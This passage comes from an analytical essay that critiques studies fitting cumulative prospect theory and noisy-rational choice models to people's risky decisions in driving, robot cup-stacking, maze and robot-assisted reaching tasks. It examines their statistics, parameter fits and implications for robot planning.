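In the last row, the driver already expects to pay the late fee, so making the light is a gain and the ticket is a loss. Loss aversion now makes accelerating less attractive, and the range of late fees that would explain stopping at low risk widens to between $25 and $106.

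### How the models scored

Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the pooled choices and scored them by the logarithm of KL divergence, where lower is better. Across all conditions, the risk-aware model scored −5.7 ± 3.3 and the noisy-rational model −3.3 ± 1.3. The models were about equally accurate at high risk, but the risk-aware model did much better at low risk. Since the overall gap was 2.4 and there was almost none at high risk, the gap at low risk must have averaged nearly 5.

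This is consistent with the lower bound on the noisy-rational model's KL divergence, which is 0.193 if 80% of people stop at low risk and 0.005 if 55% do.

A log KL of −5.7 is a divergence of about 0.003, and −3.3 is about 0.037. With only 30 people, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would have a divergence above 0.003 about two times in three, so the risk-aware model is probably fitting some of the noise.

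### Different curves at different risks

When the light rarely turned red, the fitted risk-aware model implied that drivers overestimated both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it. When the light usually turned red, the model barely changed either from its actual value. In their post for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers conclude that drivers were risk-averse in the first case and risk-neutral in the second.

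An exaggerated penalty could help explain the preference for stopping only if making the light counted as a gain. If both payments are losses, λ multiplies the late fee as well as the ticket, so its effect on the choices can't be distinguished from that of θ. The exponent β can't exceed 1 in this version of the model, so it can only shrink the ticket relative to the smaller late fee. In that case, the preference for stopping must come entirely from the probability weights.

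The difference between the two sets of curves is a bigger problem. In CPT, a single parameter, δ, sets the weights of both a 5% and a 95% chance of a loss. At δ = 0.69, these weights are 0.111 and 0.850, so a person who overweights an unlikely loss should also underweight a likely one and be somewhat too willing to accelerate at high risk. If the fitted weights are distorted at 5% but nearly accurate at 95%, Kwon and colleagues probably fitted each risk level separately. A theory of how a person chooses should use the same parameters for both levels.

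A joint fit would have been a much harder test. Suppose the late fee was $35 at both risk levels, drivers treated both payments as losses, and the 1992 curves applied. If θ is set so that 60% of people stop at low risk, the model predicts that almost everyone will stop at high risk, because the difference in value is about 50 times as large. But no more than 80% of people stopped in any condition.

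Other parameter values could come closer. For example, with δ = 0.4 and β = 1, a θ that gives 57% at low risk gives 80% at high risk. But these values describe people who barely distinguish between likely and unlikely tickets, which is a much stronger claim than that they exaggerate small risks. A joint fit would have shown whether such values were needed to fit the data.

The fee may also have differed between the two risk levels. With a single fee, the differences in expected reward at low and high risk would add up to $450, so at least one would be $225 or more. That would be hard to reconcile with the 93% result unless the rewards in those trials were even further apart.

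### Simulated aggressive drivers

The real drivers were too cautious, so Kwon and colleagues ran a simulation to check that the risk-aware model could also describe drivers who were too aggressive. They kept the chance of a red light at 95%, which made stopping the better option, and varied the share of simulated drivers who accelerated. Both models fitted well when most drivers stopped, but only the risk-aware model fitted well when most accelerated. Kwon and colleagues conclude that its advantage comes from people choosing the worse option, whether that is stopping or accelerating.

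That conclusion is correct, but it follows from the formulas without the simulation. The simulation contained no human choices, so it doesn't show that aggressive drivers distort probabilities as CPT describes.

### What the significance tests count

Kwon and colleagues report a statistically significant overall difference between the models, with t(239) = −11.5 and p < 0.001. At low risk, the result was t(119) = −17.3. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which in a paired t-test is one less than the number of pairs, so the tests used 240 pairs of scores overall and 120 at low risk.

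There were eight conditions overall and four at low risk, so each condition contributed 30 pairs. Kwon and colleagues don't say outright what these were. The pairs could be the 30 participants, but they were most likely the 30 parameter samples, as seems to be the case in the online study with 50 participants. The models were scored against the pooled share in each condition, which gives one score per parameter sample and no separate score for each person.

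If so, the p-values say almost nothing about whether another 30 drivers would behave in the same way.

A simple test on the people themselves gives a more modest result. If everyone chose at random, 21 or more of 30 people would make the same choice about 4% of the time. Four of the eight majorities for stopping were at least that large, at 70%, 73%, 77% and 80%. The other four were between 55% and 60%, which could easily happen by chance. The evidence that drivers preferred the worse option is therefore strong for a low-risk condition with an 80% majority and very weak for one with 55%.

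The differences between conditions are also small for groups of this size. The eight shares average 66%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If two thirds of drivers stopped regardless of the risk, the information or the time limit, the shares from separate groups of 30 would still have a standard deviation of almost 9 points. The shares alone are therefore weak evidence that people responded to the difference between a 5% and a 95% chance of a ticket. Because the same people answered every question, comparing each person's answers could reveal effects that are not visible in the pooled shares.

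### The cost of extra parameters

Kwon and colleagues describe the risk-aware model's extra parameters as both a strength and a limitation. They respond to the concern about overfitting by saying that both models learned from the same amount of data. This response is especially weak if they fitted each condition separately, because each fit then had only one number to match, the share of people who stopped. If the risk-aware model matched that share exactly at low risk, its log-likelihood would exceed the noisy-rational model's by 0.3 with 17 of 30 people stopping, by 2.5 with 21, and by 5.8 with 24. Under AIC, the improvement must be more than 5 to justify five extra parameters, so of these three cases, only 24 of 30 would be enough.

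AIC penalizes extra parameters heavily when a model has only a single share to match, and testing on held-out choices would be a better check. Kwon and colleagues could have fitted the parameters to the answers at 5% and used them to predict those at 95%, or fitted them to half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

### Other reasons to stop

The case for a bias also assumes that drivers cared only about the two fines. Drivers have other reasons not to run a red light, such as the danger of a crash. In their introduction, Kwon and colleagues mention a possible collision and call it rational to slow down even with a 95% chance of making the light. In the study itself, they count only the fines and call accelerating optimal at the same odds.

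A small additional cost would change the ranking. If the late fee is $35, stopping has the higher expected reward once running a red light costs the driver more than $700 in total, which is $200 more than the ticket. The noisy-rational model could then match any majority for stopping without distorting probabilities.

An omitted cost of this kind would also produce the pattern in the fitted curves. At high risk, stopping is already the better option, so no distortion is needed to explain it. At low risk, the fitted model would have to exaggerate the chance of a red light or the size of the penalty to make up for the missing cost. The 93% result doesn't rule this out, because a large enough advantage for accelerating could outweigh the extra cost.

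The participants were also answering a survey, with no car and no real fine. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this matters little for simple gambles, where people choose in much the same way whether or not the money is real. It may matter more for behaviour around machines. UC San Diego's 2024 conference paper *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?* describes an online experiment in which people underestimated how much risk they were willing to take. If drivers do the same, more of them would accelerate on the road than in the survey.

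Researchers still use CPT to model drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, presents it as a formal framework for drivers' limited rationality and cites work that reproduces cautious and risk-seeking driving by adjusting CPT's parameters. The survey also covers alternative models in which drivers adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they feel steady, and reports that these match recorded driving better than models that maximise efficiency.

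A better prediction might not change much about what the autonomous car should do. Suppose 75% of drivers stop when the risk is low. The risk-aware model can predict this share, while the noisy-rational model predicts at most 50%. But a car that turned left because of the 75% prediction would turn into the path of one driver in four, so it should wait under either model. A more accurate prediction is more useful when a wrong guess causes a short delay instead of a collision. The driving study measured only predictions, and the car never acted on them.

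## Stacking cups with a robot arm

In the second task that Kwon and colleagues studied, a person and a robot arm build a tower from five cups on the table between them. A wrong prediction about the person wastes only a few seconds, rather than causing a crash as it can with a driver. A stable tower takes more work, never falls and earns 20 points. An unstable tower is quicker to build and earns 105 points if it stands, but it falls 80% of the time and then earns nothing. The expected reward is therefore 20 points for the stable tower and 0.2 × 105 = 21 points for the unstable one.

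The robot has the position and size of every cup and can pick them up and place them, but it has no information about which tower the person has in mind. Kwon and colleagues first used an online survey to test how well the two models predict people's choices. They then had people build towers with the robot to test whether better predictions helped.

### The online survey

Of the survey's 50 participants, 14 were Stanford affiliates and 36 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kwon and colleagues told participants how many points each tower was worth but not how often it fell. Instead, participants watched five videos of each tower. The stable tower stood in all five, and the unstable tower stood in one. Each participant then said which tower they would build.

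In the 2021 version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues report that 84% of people, or 42 of the 50, chose the stable tower. (The Stanford AI Lab post gives the same figure but attributes it to "preliminary studies".) If everyone had chosen at random, a majority this large for the stable tower would occur less than once in a million surveys. This is much stronger evidence of a preference for the worse option than the yellow-light study provided.

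The risk-aware model had a log KL divergence of −8.7 ± 3.0, and the noisy-rational model had −1.3 ± 0.01. The second figure is close to the best the noisy-rational model could have done. With 84% of people choosing the worse option, its KL divergence can't be lower than

ln 2 − H(0.84) = 0.693 − 0.440 = 0.253

and the natural logarithm of 0.253 is −1.37. The small remaining gap may come from the sampling method. The best θ is 0, but Metropolis-Hastings also draws values slightly above 0. With 50 people and no prior preference among values of θ, the draws would average about 0.05 per point, which gives a mean log KL of about −1.30. They would also vary by more than the reported 0.01, so this may not be the whole explanation.

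The risk-aware model's score corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.0002, which means its predicted share is within one percentage point of 84%. Each participant accounts for two percentage points, so the extra precision is not evidence that the model is correct.

The risk-aware model still scores better after a penalty for its extra parameters. Matching the 84% exactly raises the log-likelihood by 50 × 0.253 = 12.7. Twice that is 25.3, which exceeds the penalty for five extra parameters under both AIC (10) and BIC (19.6). The data are clearly inconsistent with the idea that people maximise expected points with random errors, but it is much less clear what should replace it.

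### Curved utility or distorted probabilities

Cumulative prospect theory with its 1992 parameters wrongly ranks the unstable tower above the stable one. The stable tower has a value of 20^0.88 = 14.0. The unstable tower's 105 points have a value of 60.1, and a 20% chance has a weight of 0.261, which gives the tower a value of 15.7. If the researcher fixes the curves at these parameters and fits only θ, the best θ is 0, and the risk-aware model has the same KL divergence as the noisy-rational model, 0.253.

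Probability weighting causes the error. With α = 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, the unstable tower is worth only 12.0 and the stable one ranks first. The weighting curve raises the unstable tower's 20% chance of success, but it lowers high probabilities such as the gamble's 80% chance of success in the $100/$130 example, so weighting had the opposite effect there.

A slight curve in the utility of points is enough to explain the majority. Without probability weighting, the stable tower ranks first when

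20^α > 0.2 × 105^α

which holds for any α below ln 5 / ln 5.25, or about 0.97. With the weighting curve at its 1992 setting, α must be below about 0.81. The table compares four settings:

| α | γ | Value of stable tower | Value of unstable tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
| 0.88 | 0.61 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.5 | 8.6 |

The second and fourth rows can both match the 84% exactly with a suitable θ. Probability weighting could also explain the majority with linear utility, but only if γ were below about 0.36. Distortion that strong would give even a 20% chance less weight than its actual probability.

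These explanations make very different predictions about other towers, so one more survey question could have distinguished them. Suppose the unstable tower stood 80% of the time and earned 26 points, for an expected reward of 20.8. With θ fitted to the original 84%, the explanation in the second row predicts that 21% of people would build the stable tower, while the one in the fourth row predicts 99%.

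CPT's prediction also depends on the reference point. Kwon and colleagues' formula treats every positive score as a gain. Someone who already thinks of the 20 points as theirs would see the unstable tower as a 20% chance of gaining 85 points and an 80% chance of losing 20. With the 1992 parameters, that gamble has a value of about −8, compared with zero for the stable tower, so CPT correctly predicts the majority's choice of the stable tower. But a researcher who picks the reference point after seeing the choices can't count the match as a successful prediction.

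Participants may also have misjudged the odds. The two towers have equal expected rewards when the unstable one stands 20/105 of the time, or about 19%. Anyone who put its chance below that would expect more points from the stable tower. If everyone believed the chance was 15%, the noisy-rational model would match the 84% with θ at about 0.39 per point. Five videos are too few to tell 15% from 20%, and the survey's results can't show whether people misjudged the probability or knew it and distorted it.

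A slight dislike of seeing a tower collapse, which the points leave out, would have a similar effect. If people would give up more than 1.25 points to avoid that, the stable tower is the better choice. The extra work it requires would make it less attractive, though perhaps only slightly in a survey where nobody had to do the work.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that whether people choose the worse option depends most on how close the expected rewards are. The cup task fits this conclusion, since choosing the stable tower gives up only one point of expected reward out of 21. With a gap this small, minor errors in the researcher's account of what people want and believe could also change which tower ranks higher.

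### From a prediction to a movement

The robot needs to predict what the person will do because they both move at the same time. Kwon and colleagues describe the general problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions made without full knowledge of the current situation.

For each action the person might take, the planner lists the situations that could follow and their probabilities, which depend partly on what the robot does. It also calculates the person's expected future reward from each situation. These rewards take the place of the money or points in a one-off gamble, and either choice model can turn them into probabilities for the person's next action. The planner then chooses the robot action with the highest expected reward under those probabilities.

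The person's choice may also depend on what they expect from the robot. The simplest version of the model assumes that the person treats every robot action as equally likely. A more sophisticated version assumes that the person predicts the robot's actions and chooses the best response to that prediction.

With the noisy-rational model, the robot prepared for the unstable tower and reached for the nearest cup, the efficient first move. A person who wanted the stable tower often reached for the same cup, and the robot then had to undo its move and plan a new one. With the risk-aware model, the robot prepared for the stable tower and reached for a cup that would help build it.

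A robot could avoid most of these clashes with a fairly crude prediction. If preparing for the wrong tower causes the same delay either way, the robot should prepare for the more likely tower. The noisy-rational model never gives the stable tower a probability above one half, however many choices the researcher collects. A model that gives it 51% would produce the same movement as one that gives it 84%, so expected utility with α = 0.95 would have sent the arm to the same cup as CPT.

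The threshold moves if one mistake causes a longer delay than the other. For example, a noisy-rational robot with θ = 0 would prepare for the stable tower if wrongly preparing for the unstable one caused the longer delay.

### Building towers in person

Ten members of the Stanford community took part in the in-person study, and six of them had worked with the robot before. Kwon and colleagues encouraged them to earn as many points as possible. Each participant first built ten practice towers and learned from experience how often each type of tower fell. The robot used each model for half of these towers, in a mixed order. Each participant then built one final tower with each model, and the researchers balanced which model came first.

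People built the stable tower in 75% of trials, or 15 of 20 if the figure refers to the final towers. A robot that always prepared for the unstable tower would be wrong three times as often as one that always prepared for the stable tower.

When the robot used the risk-aware model, teams finished faster (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05) and the robot's hand travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24, p < 0.05). These tests treat each person as a data point, whereas the online test most likely used parameter samples. The average time saved was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual savings. This is a large effect, but ten people are too few to estimate its size precisely.

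The result for distance is significant at the 0.05 level only with a one-sided test; a two-sided test with t(9) = 2.24 gives p = 0.052. Kwon and colleagues treat distance as a measure of safety because the robot had to take a longer path after getting in someone's way. The measure is indirect, since a robot can take a long path without coming near anyone or a short one that ends in a collision.

In the survey, participants rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient (t(9) = 3.01, p < 0.05) and tended to prefer it (t(9) = 2.09, p < 0.07). They also gave it higher average ratings for enjoyment, for understanding their behaviour and for predicting their choices, but these differences were not statistically significant. The efficiency result, with a p-value of about 0.015, would not be significant after a strict correction for the survey's six comparisons.

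Some participants did notice the clashes. One wrote that the robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

Kwon and colleagues did not compare their robot with one that always prepares for the stable tower. Such a robot could have done as well in this task without any model of choice, because most people built that tower. They stress that their method differs from making a robot cautious in every situation because it responds to what people prefer. Testing that difference would require a second task in which most people take the risk.

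The robot might have done even better by tracking each person's choices. A robot that expects every partner to build the stable tower will get in the way of the minority who don't, and the ten practice trials would have given it a good idea of who those people were.

### Learning a partner's attitude to risk

*Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) addresses this problem with an agent that adapts to a partner whose attitude to risk it doesn't know at the start. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to work out what others believe and want.

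A simple example using Bayes' rule shows how this kind of learning can work. Suppose a robot starts out believing that its partner is equally likely to be either of two types. One type builds the stable tower 90% of the time and the other 20%. After the partner builds one stable tower, the probability of the first type rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. After a second, it is 95%. The predicted chance that the next tower will be stable rises from 55% to 77% and then to 87%.

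In simulations, Smith and Zhang found that their agent coordinated better with such a partner than an agent that assumed a rational one. They report significant improvements in team performance, how smoothly the two worked together, how well the agent respected its partner's attitude to risk, and predictability. They write in their lay summary that the results "suggest" the method will work with people who have these biases. The simulated partners had the kind of bias the agent was designed to detect, so the simulations can't show whether people's choices follow the same pattern.

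The earlier *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) tries to learn similar quantities from recorded behaviour. It considers two people leaving a room through different doors while avoiding obstacles and each other, and aims to recover their rewards, their CPT parameters and how many steps ahead they reason about each other. An adaptive robot has less data, because it must act before it has seen much of its partner's behaviour.

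Attitude to risk is also hard to reduce to a single label. Under the 1992 parameters, the same person would choose a 20% chance of 105 points over a sure 20, but would choose a sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130. A robot that labelled this person "risk-seeking" after the first choice would mispredict the second.

### When the robot has the wrong model

Smith and Zhang also ran a trial with people, which they summarise in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). The robot in this trial used a fixed assumption about its partner's attitude to risk instead of learning it, and the researchers tested what happened when that assumption was wrong.

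They built CPT into Q-learning, a method in which an agent gradually improves its estimate Q(s, a) of how much future reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. For each situation that could come next, the method adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of that situation. It then treats these totals as the outcomes of a gamble, takes their CPT value V, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it:

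Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(V − Q(s, a))

Here η is the learning rate. With the 1992 parameters and no later steps, the estimate for the unstable tower would settle at 15.7 instead of 21. To handle two agents, Smith and Zhang combined this rule with a softmax model in which each agent reasons a limited number of steps about the other. They trained the robot's strategies on a range of CPT parameters, so they needed no human data.

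Applying CPT at every step makes the prediction depend on how the designer divides up the task. With γ = 0.61, a 25% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.291, which is above the true probability. If the same chance is split into two successive steps with a 50% chance each, the weights multiply to 0.421 × 0.421 = 0.177, which is below it.

The analysis covered 38 people, who each played seven games in which they pursued a target with the robot and could take risks along the way. Some robots assumed their partner was risk-averse and others assumed their partner was risk-seeking. Smith and Zhang deliberately paired participants with robots whose assumption about them was either right or wrong. When it was wrong, teams earned less reward, completed fewer games successfully and took longer per game. Participants also rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust fell over time.

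Teams took more risks when the robot wrongly assumed that a risk-averse person was risk-seeking, and fewer when it made the opposite mistake. A robot with the wrong assumption can therefore lead the team to take more or less risk than its partner wants, which adds to the delays that Kwon and colleagues observed.

The trial did not test whether CPT describes people's choices. Smith and Zhang could not observe anyone's true attitude to risk, so they tried to induce one through instructions. They told some participants that a large penalty was likely, to make them cautious, and told others that a small penalty was unlikely, to make them bold. They excluded eight people whose play did not fit the instructions. Someone who maximised expected reward would also avoid a likely large penalty and risk an unlikely small one, so a noisy-rational model that used the stated penalties and probabilities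 could predict the same difference between the groups.

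## Fits to single people in a maze and a reaching task

The pooled shares of drivers and tower builders can't show how any one person chooses. Two small studies fitted models to each person separately, using far fewer choices per person than the hundreds collected in some laboratory studies of lotteries. In the first, from the appendix to the 2020 paper by Kwon and colleagues, people found their way through a maze. In the second, they reached for a target while holding a robot that sometimes pushed their hand off course.

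### A maze with two possible maps

Kwon and colleagues had 17 people, with a median age of 23, each play two maze games. Every maze had one start, two goals and a reward on each square, and came in two versions with the same walls but different rewards. Players could see the rewards in both versions but didn't know which one they were in. They had a 95% chance of being in the first version and a 5% chance of being in the second, which included some large rewards and penalties. Players had two minutes, and had to reach a goal in the fewest possible moves, so they couldn't explore or turn back.

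The driving and cup studies involved a single decision, but a path through a maze is a series of them, and a good move may pay off only later. Kwon and colleagues therefore used value iteration, which works backwards from the goals:

1. Give each goal a value equal to its own reward.
2. Give every other square a value equal to its own reward plus the highest value among the squares the player can move to next.
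3. Repeat until the values stop changing.

Each square has one value for each version of the maze, so moving onto it is a gamble with a 95% chance of the first value and a 5% chance of the second. The noisy-rational model averages the two values, and the risk-aware model applies CPT to them. The softmax turns the results into a probability for each move, and the log-likelihood of a path is the sum of the log probabilities of its moves.

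A move with no alternative has a probability of 1 and adds nothing to the sum, so only moves at forks affect it. The 2021 version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues marks rewards on just 16 roads across the two mazes, which suggests that a player met only a few forks in each.

The published formula for extending the models from one decision to several contains an approximation, although the post for the Stanford AI Lab calls this step straightforward. The formula calculates the values for each version as if the player will know from then on which version they are in. Suppose a square leads to a fork between a sure 2 points and a road that gives 25 in the second version and nothing in the first. The formula values the square at 2 in the first version and 25 in the second, for a probability-weighted average of 3.15. But a player who still doesn't know the version at the fork can expect at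 most 2, so both models overvalue squares like this one.

### A bold choice and a cautious one

At that fork, which was in the test maze, 12 of the 17 players took the road with a 5% chance of 25 points instead of the sure 2. The risky road's expected reward is only 1.25 points, so the noisy-rational model ranks it second. With the 1992 parameters, 25 points have a value of 17.0 and a 5% chance has a weight of 0.132, so the road's CPT value is 2.2. The sure 2 points have a value of 1.8, so CPT ranks the risky road first.

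Curved utility can't replace probability weighting here as easily as it could in the cup task. With undistorted probabilities, the long shot ranks first only if α is above about 1.19, but Kwon and colleagues cap α at 1. The majority is not very secure, though, because if everyone had chosen at random, there would still be about a 7% chance that 12 or more of the 17 would take the long shot.

At another fork, 15 of the 17 made the opposite kind of choice and took the safer road. It gave 0.9 points in the first version and 1 in the second, while the other road gave 1.6 in the first and lost 8.4 in the second. The safer road had the lower expected reward, about 0.91 against 1.10, but the higher value under CPT, 0.92 against −0.43. By chance, a majority this large for the safer road would occur about once in 900 tries.

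At least ten players must have made both choices. One set of CPT parameters predicts this combination, which no single label such as "risk-averse" can describe.

The two gambles were not independent, however, because one draw decided the version for the whole maze. Anyone who took the long shot was already insured against the loss of 8.4, since both could happen only in the second version. If every player met both forks, as the counts suggest, the combined results were as follows, leaving out any other rewards on the way:

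| Roads taken | Total, first version (95%) | Total, second version (5%) | Expected reward | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 2 and safer road | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.91 | 2.56 |
| Sure 2 and riskier road | 3.6 | −6.4 | 3.10 | 1.16 |
| Long shot and safer road | 0.9 | 26.0 | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Long shot and riskier road | 1.6 | 16.6 | 2.35 | 2.87 |

The combination that the two majorities chose still ranks first under CPT and last under expected reward. I think this is stronger evidence for CPT than anything in the driving or cup studies, because CPT predicts the choice with the 1992 parameters, without any fitting. But the combination also gives a chance at 26, the highest possible total, so players who simply wanted that chance would have taken the same two roads.

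### Scores on the second maze

Kwon and colleagues fitted each player's parameters on one maze and calculated the log-likelihood of the same player's held-out path through the other. The risk-aware model did better on average, and a paired t-test across players gave p < 0.05. Each player is one data point in this test, unlike in most of the paper's other tests.

Its weakness is that one path provides little data. A player who passes three forks makes only three choices, and the risk-aware model has six parameters. Even θ alone can be hard to estimate. If a player takes the road with the higher expected reward at every fork of the first maze, the noisy-rational likelihood keeps rising as θ grows, so the data put no upper limit on θ. Kwon and colleagues used the average of their Metropolis-Hastings samples, which in such a case depends mainly on the range of values they allowed or considered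 plausible beforehand.

That arbitrary value has a large effect on the score. Suppose the player takes the long shot in the second maze. At θ = 1, the noisy-rational model gives the choice at that fork a 32% probability, a log-likelihood of −1.1. At θ = 5, the probability is 2% and the log-likelihood is −3.8. A model of random choice would score −0.7. The noisy-rational model could therefore lose because a few easy forks had made its predictions overconfident.

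One score was so far from the rest that Kwon and colleagues left it off their plot and marked it with an arrow. With 17 players, a score like that can shift the result of a t-test in either direction. The number of players each model predicted better would be less sensitive to it.

### Reaching with a robot that may push sideways

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, studied choices that people made through how they used their muscles. Ten people held the handle of a robot on a table and had half a second to reach a target 25 cm ahead. The robot either helped by moving straight forward or disturbed the reach by moving to the left. Before each reach, a screen showed the probability of a disturbance, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

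The person could relax and let the robot do the work, or compensate in advance by pushing to the right. The researchers set the strength of the disturbance at 80% of the greatest force the person could hold for three seconds, so compensating took real effort. They counted a reach as compensated if the person pushed with an average force of more than 10 newtons for at least a second before the start.

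Each person did two rounds of five blocks, one block per probability. A block ended after ten successful reaches, so everyone made at least 100 choices. That is many more than in the maze, but they covered only five different decision problems.

### How the model reduces to logistic regression

Lin and colleagues value a success at 1 and a failure at −1, and subtract an effort cost C when the person compensates. Let p be the probability of a disturbance and w(p) the weight the person gives it. In their model, compensating always succeeds and is worth 1 − C. Relaxing succeeds only if the robot helps, and is worth

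(1 − w(p)) − w(p) = 1 − 2w(p)

Compensating is therefore better by 2w(p) − C, and the softmax gives

P(compensate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(2w(p) − C)))

The weights follow the Prelec function, w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a), where a sets the curvature and b sets the height. The model's four free parameters are a, b, C and θ.

At a = b = 1, the weight w(p) equals p, and the formula becomes

P(compensate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−θC + 2θp)))

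The noisy-rational model here is a logistic regression on the probability of a disturbance, with intercept −θC and slope 2θ. Lin and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to each person as a purely statistical alternative. Its two coefficients can be read as an effort cost and a rationality coefficient, so the comparison is close to one between a noisy-rational and a risk-aware model.

The match isn't perfect, because the regression allows a positive intercept, which would mean that people enjoy the effort. Lin and colleagues also fitted the regression with mild prior assumptions about the coefficients, but fitted the CPT model by maximum likelihood within fixed limits.

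Their CPT model leaves out the curved value function and loss aversion. It couldn't have estimated loss aversion from this task anyway, because a person who hates failing would make the same choices as a person who doesn't mind effort. If a failure counted as −3 instead of −1, doubling C and halving θ would give exactly the same predictions.

### Five people who weighed effort against risk

Five of the ten compensated more often as a disturbance became more likely. The table lists their C and θ, converted from their published regression coefficients, beside the CPT fits. The last two columns give the probability of a disturbance at which each model predicts an even split between relaxing and compensating.

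| Participant | C, regression | C, CPT | θ, regression | θ, CPT | CPT weight of a 10% chance | Even split, regression | Even split, CPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P02 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 55% | 54% |
| P03 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 0.33 | 55% | 56% |
| P05 | 1.13 | 1.55 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 57% | 48% |
| P06 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 0.40 | 48% | 48% |
| P07 | 1.02 | 1.34 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.45 | 51% | 51% |

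For four of these people, the two models place the switching point within about one percentage point of each other, but their explanations for the switch differ much more. Three of the CPT fits roughly double θ, and the weight of a 10% chance ranges from 0.01 to 0.45. The choices are therefore enough to estimate the switching point well, but they provide little information about how the person perceives probability.

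Lin and colleagues found that the two models produced similar curves, and that a and b changed a lot when the search started from different values. They say their results don't show CPT to be the best model. Eight of the ten CPT fits ended with at least one parameter at the edge of its allowed range, which supports their caution.

I am less convinced by their claim that people underestimated a 10% chance of a disturbance and overestimated a 90% chance. Their evidence is that people typically compensated less than 10% of the time at the lowest probability and often more than 90% of the time at the highest. But someone who perceives the probabilities correctly has no reason to compensate at matching rates. With C = 1 and no noise, the best policy is never to compensate at 10% and always at 90%. The regression for P06, which contains no distortion, predicts 3% and 98%.

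The claimed pattern is also the reverse of the usual one in CPT, where people overweight small probabilities. Three of the five fitted curves overweight a 10% chance, which contradicts the claim.

Lin and colleagues attribute the frequent compensation at 90% to strong loss aversion, but a simpler explanation is that people wanted to finish in fewer reaches. If relaxing fails whenever the robot pushes sideways, someone who relaxed throughout the 90% block would need about 100 reaches to get ten successes, while someone who compensated every time would need about ten.

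### Five people who nearly always compensated

The other five compensated at almost every probability, and Lin and colleagues call them strongly risk-averse. But if C is below 0.2, compensating has the higher expected value even when the chance of a disturbance is only 10%. One participant told the researchers that "the extra effort is not a concern", which means they didn't much mind the effort and isn't evidence about their attitude to risk. Another said they trusted themselves more than the robot, so they may have doubted the probabilities on the screen.

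The CPT model put C at 0.01, the lowest value allowed, for all five, but the data do not single out that value. When someone compensates on every reach, the likelihood approaches its maximum as θ grows, for any C below 0.2. A person with C = 0.01 would also compensate against a 5% chance of a disturbance, whereas one with C = 0.19 would relax, but the experiment did not test that chance. Adding a weighting curve widens the range of possible values. The fitted curve for P08 gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.47, which allows any C up to 0.94.

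This follows from Helzner's point that softmax choices depend only on the differences in value between options. The reaching task has five such differences. Varied choices show roughly how large each one is, but if a person always compensates, their choices show only that all five are well above zero.

Logistic regression has the same problem. Two people, P08 and P10, showed too little variation for a stable fit, so Lin and colleagues capped their intercepts at 10. Their listed slopes, 7.26 and 8.87, are identical to those of the participants listed just before them, so they were probably carried over from the previous fits, not estimated. Lin and colleagues argue that a wide uncertainty range indicates a decisive strategy. That reasonably describes what the person did, but a robot would still have to guess what the same person would do at a new probability or level of effort.

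The order of the blocks is also a problem. Some people went from 10% up to 90% and others from 90% down to 10%. Some of the people who nearly always compensated behaved differently only in their first block, which suggests they were still learning. For someone who started at 10%, relaxing at first and compensating later looks like a response to rising risk. Using both orders balances the group averages, but it can't correct the fit to a single person.

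A common remedy for scarce data is a hierarchical model, which *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013) recommends for estimating individual parameters. It estimates everyone's parameters together, assuming that they come from a shared group distribution. If a person's choices provide little information about C, their estimate will be close to the group's typical value. This works well if people are similar but not identical. In the reaching task, the effort costs seem to form two clusters, one near 0 and one near 1. A single bell-shaped distribution would pull estimates towards a middle value that may describe nobody, so the model would need to allow for two types.

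### Choosing more informative questions

A researcher can also ask better questions by using the answers so far to choose the next one. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that starts with a list of candidate risk preferences and treats them all as equally likely. It usually selects the question that best separates the two candidates that are currently most probable. Occasionally it uses two random candidates instead, so that it doesn't ignore the rest.

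To measure how well a question separates two candidates, the method calculates how much value is lost under each candidate when its best option is replaced by the other's. It then multiplies the two losses. If both candidates have the same best option, the product is zero and the question doesn't help distinguish them.

A player who maximises expected reward values the maze's long shot, a 5% chance of 25 points, at 1.25 points, while one with a straight value function and the 1992 weighting curve values it at 3.29. Against a sure 1 point, both would gamble, so the product is zero. Against a sure 2, the first would lose 0.75 by gambling and the second would lose 1.29 by not gambling, so the product is 0.97. The product is largest, at 1.04, when the sure amount is 2.27, halfway between the two valuations. Kwon and colleagues' fork was therefore close to ideal for telling these two players apart.

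By the same reasoning, people who always compensate in the reaching task would be better tested at disturbance probabilities below 10%. For the others, varying the points for success and failure would help, because each person has one switching point for a given set of rewards, and moving it would reveal more of the weighting curve.

After each answer, the method raises the probability of the candidates that favoured the chosen option and lowers that of the others. It makes small changes because people make mistakes. At the setting used in the paper's tests, one answer changes the odds between two candidates that disagree on the question by a factor of 1.22. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 29 such questions on average if a person picks their preferred option 90% of the time, and about 115 if they pick it 60% of the time.

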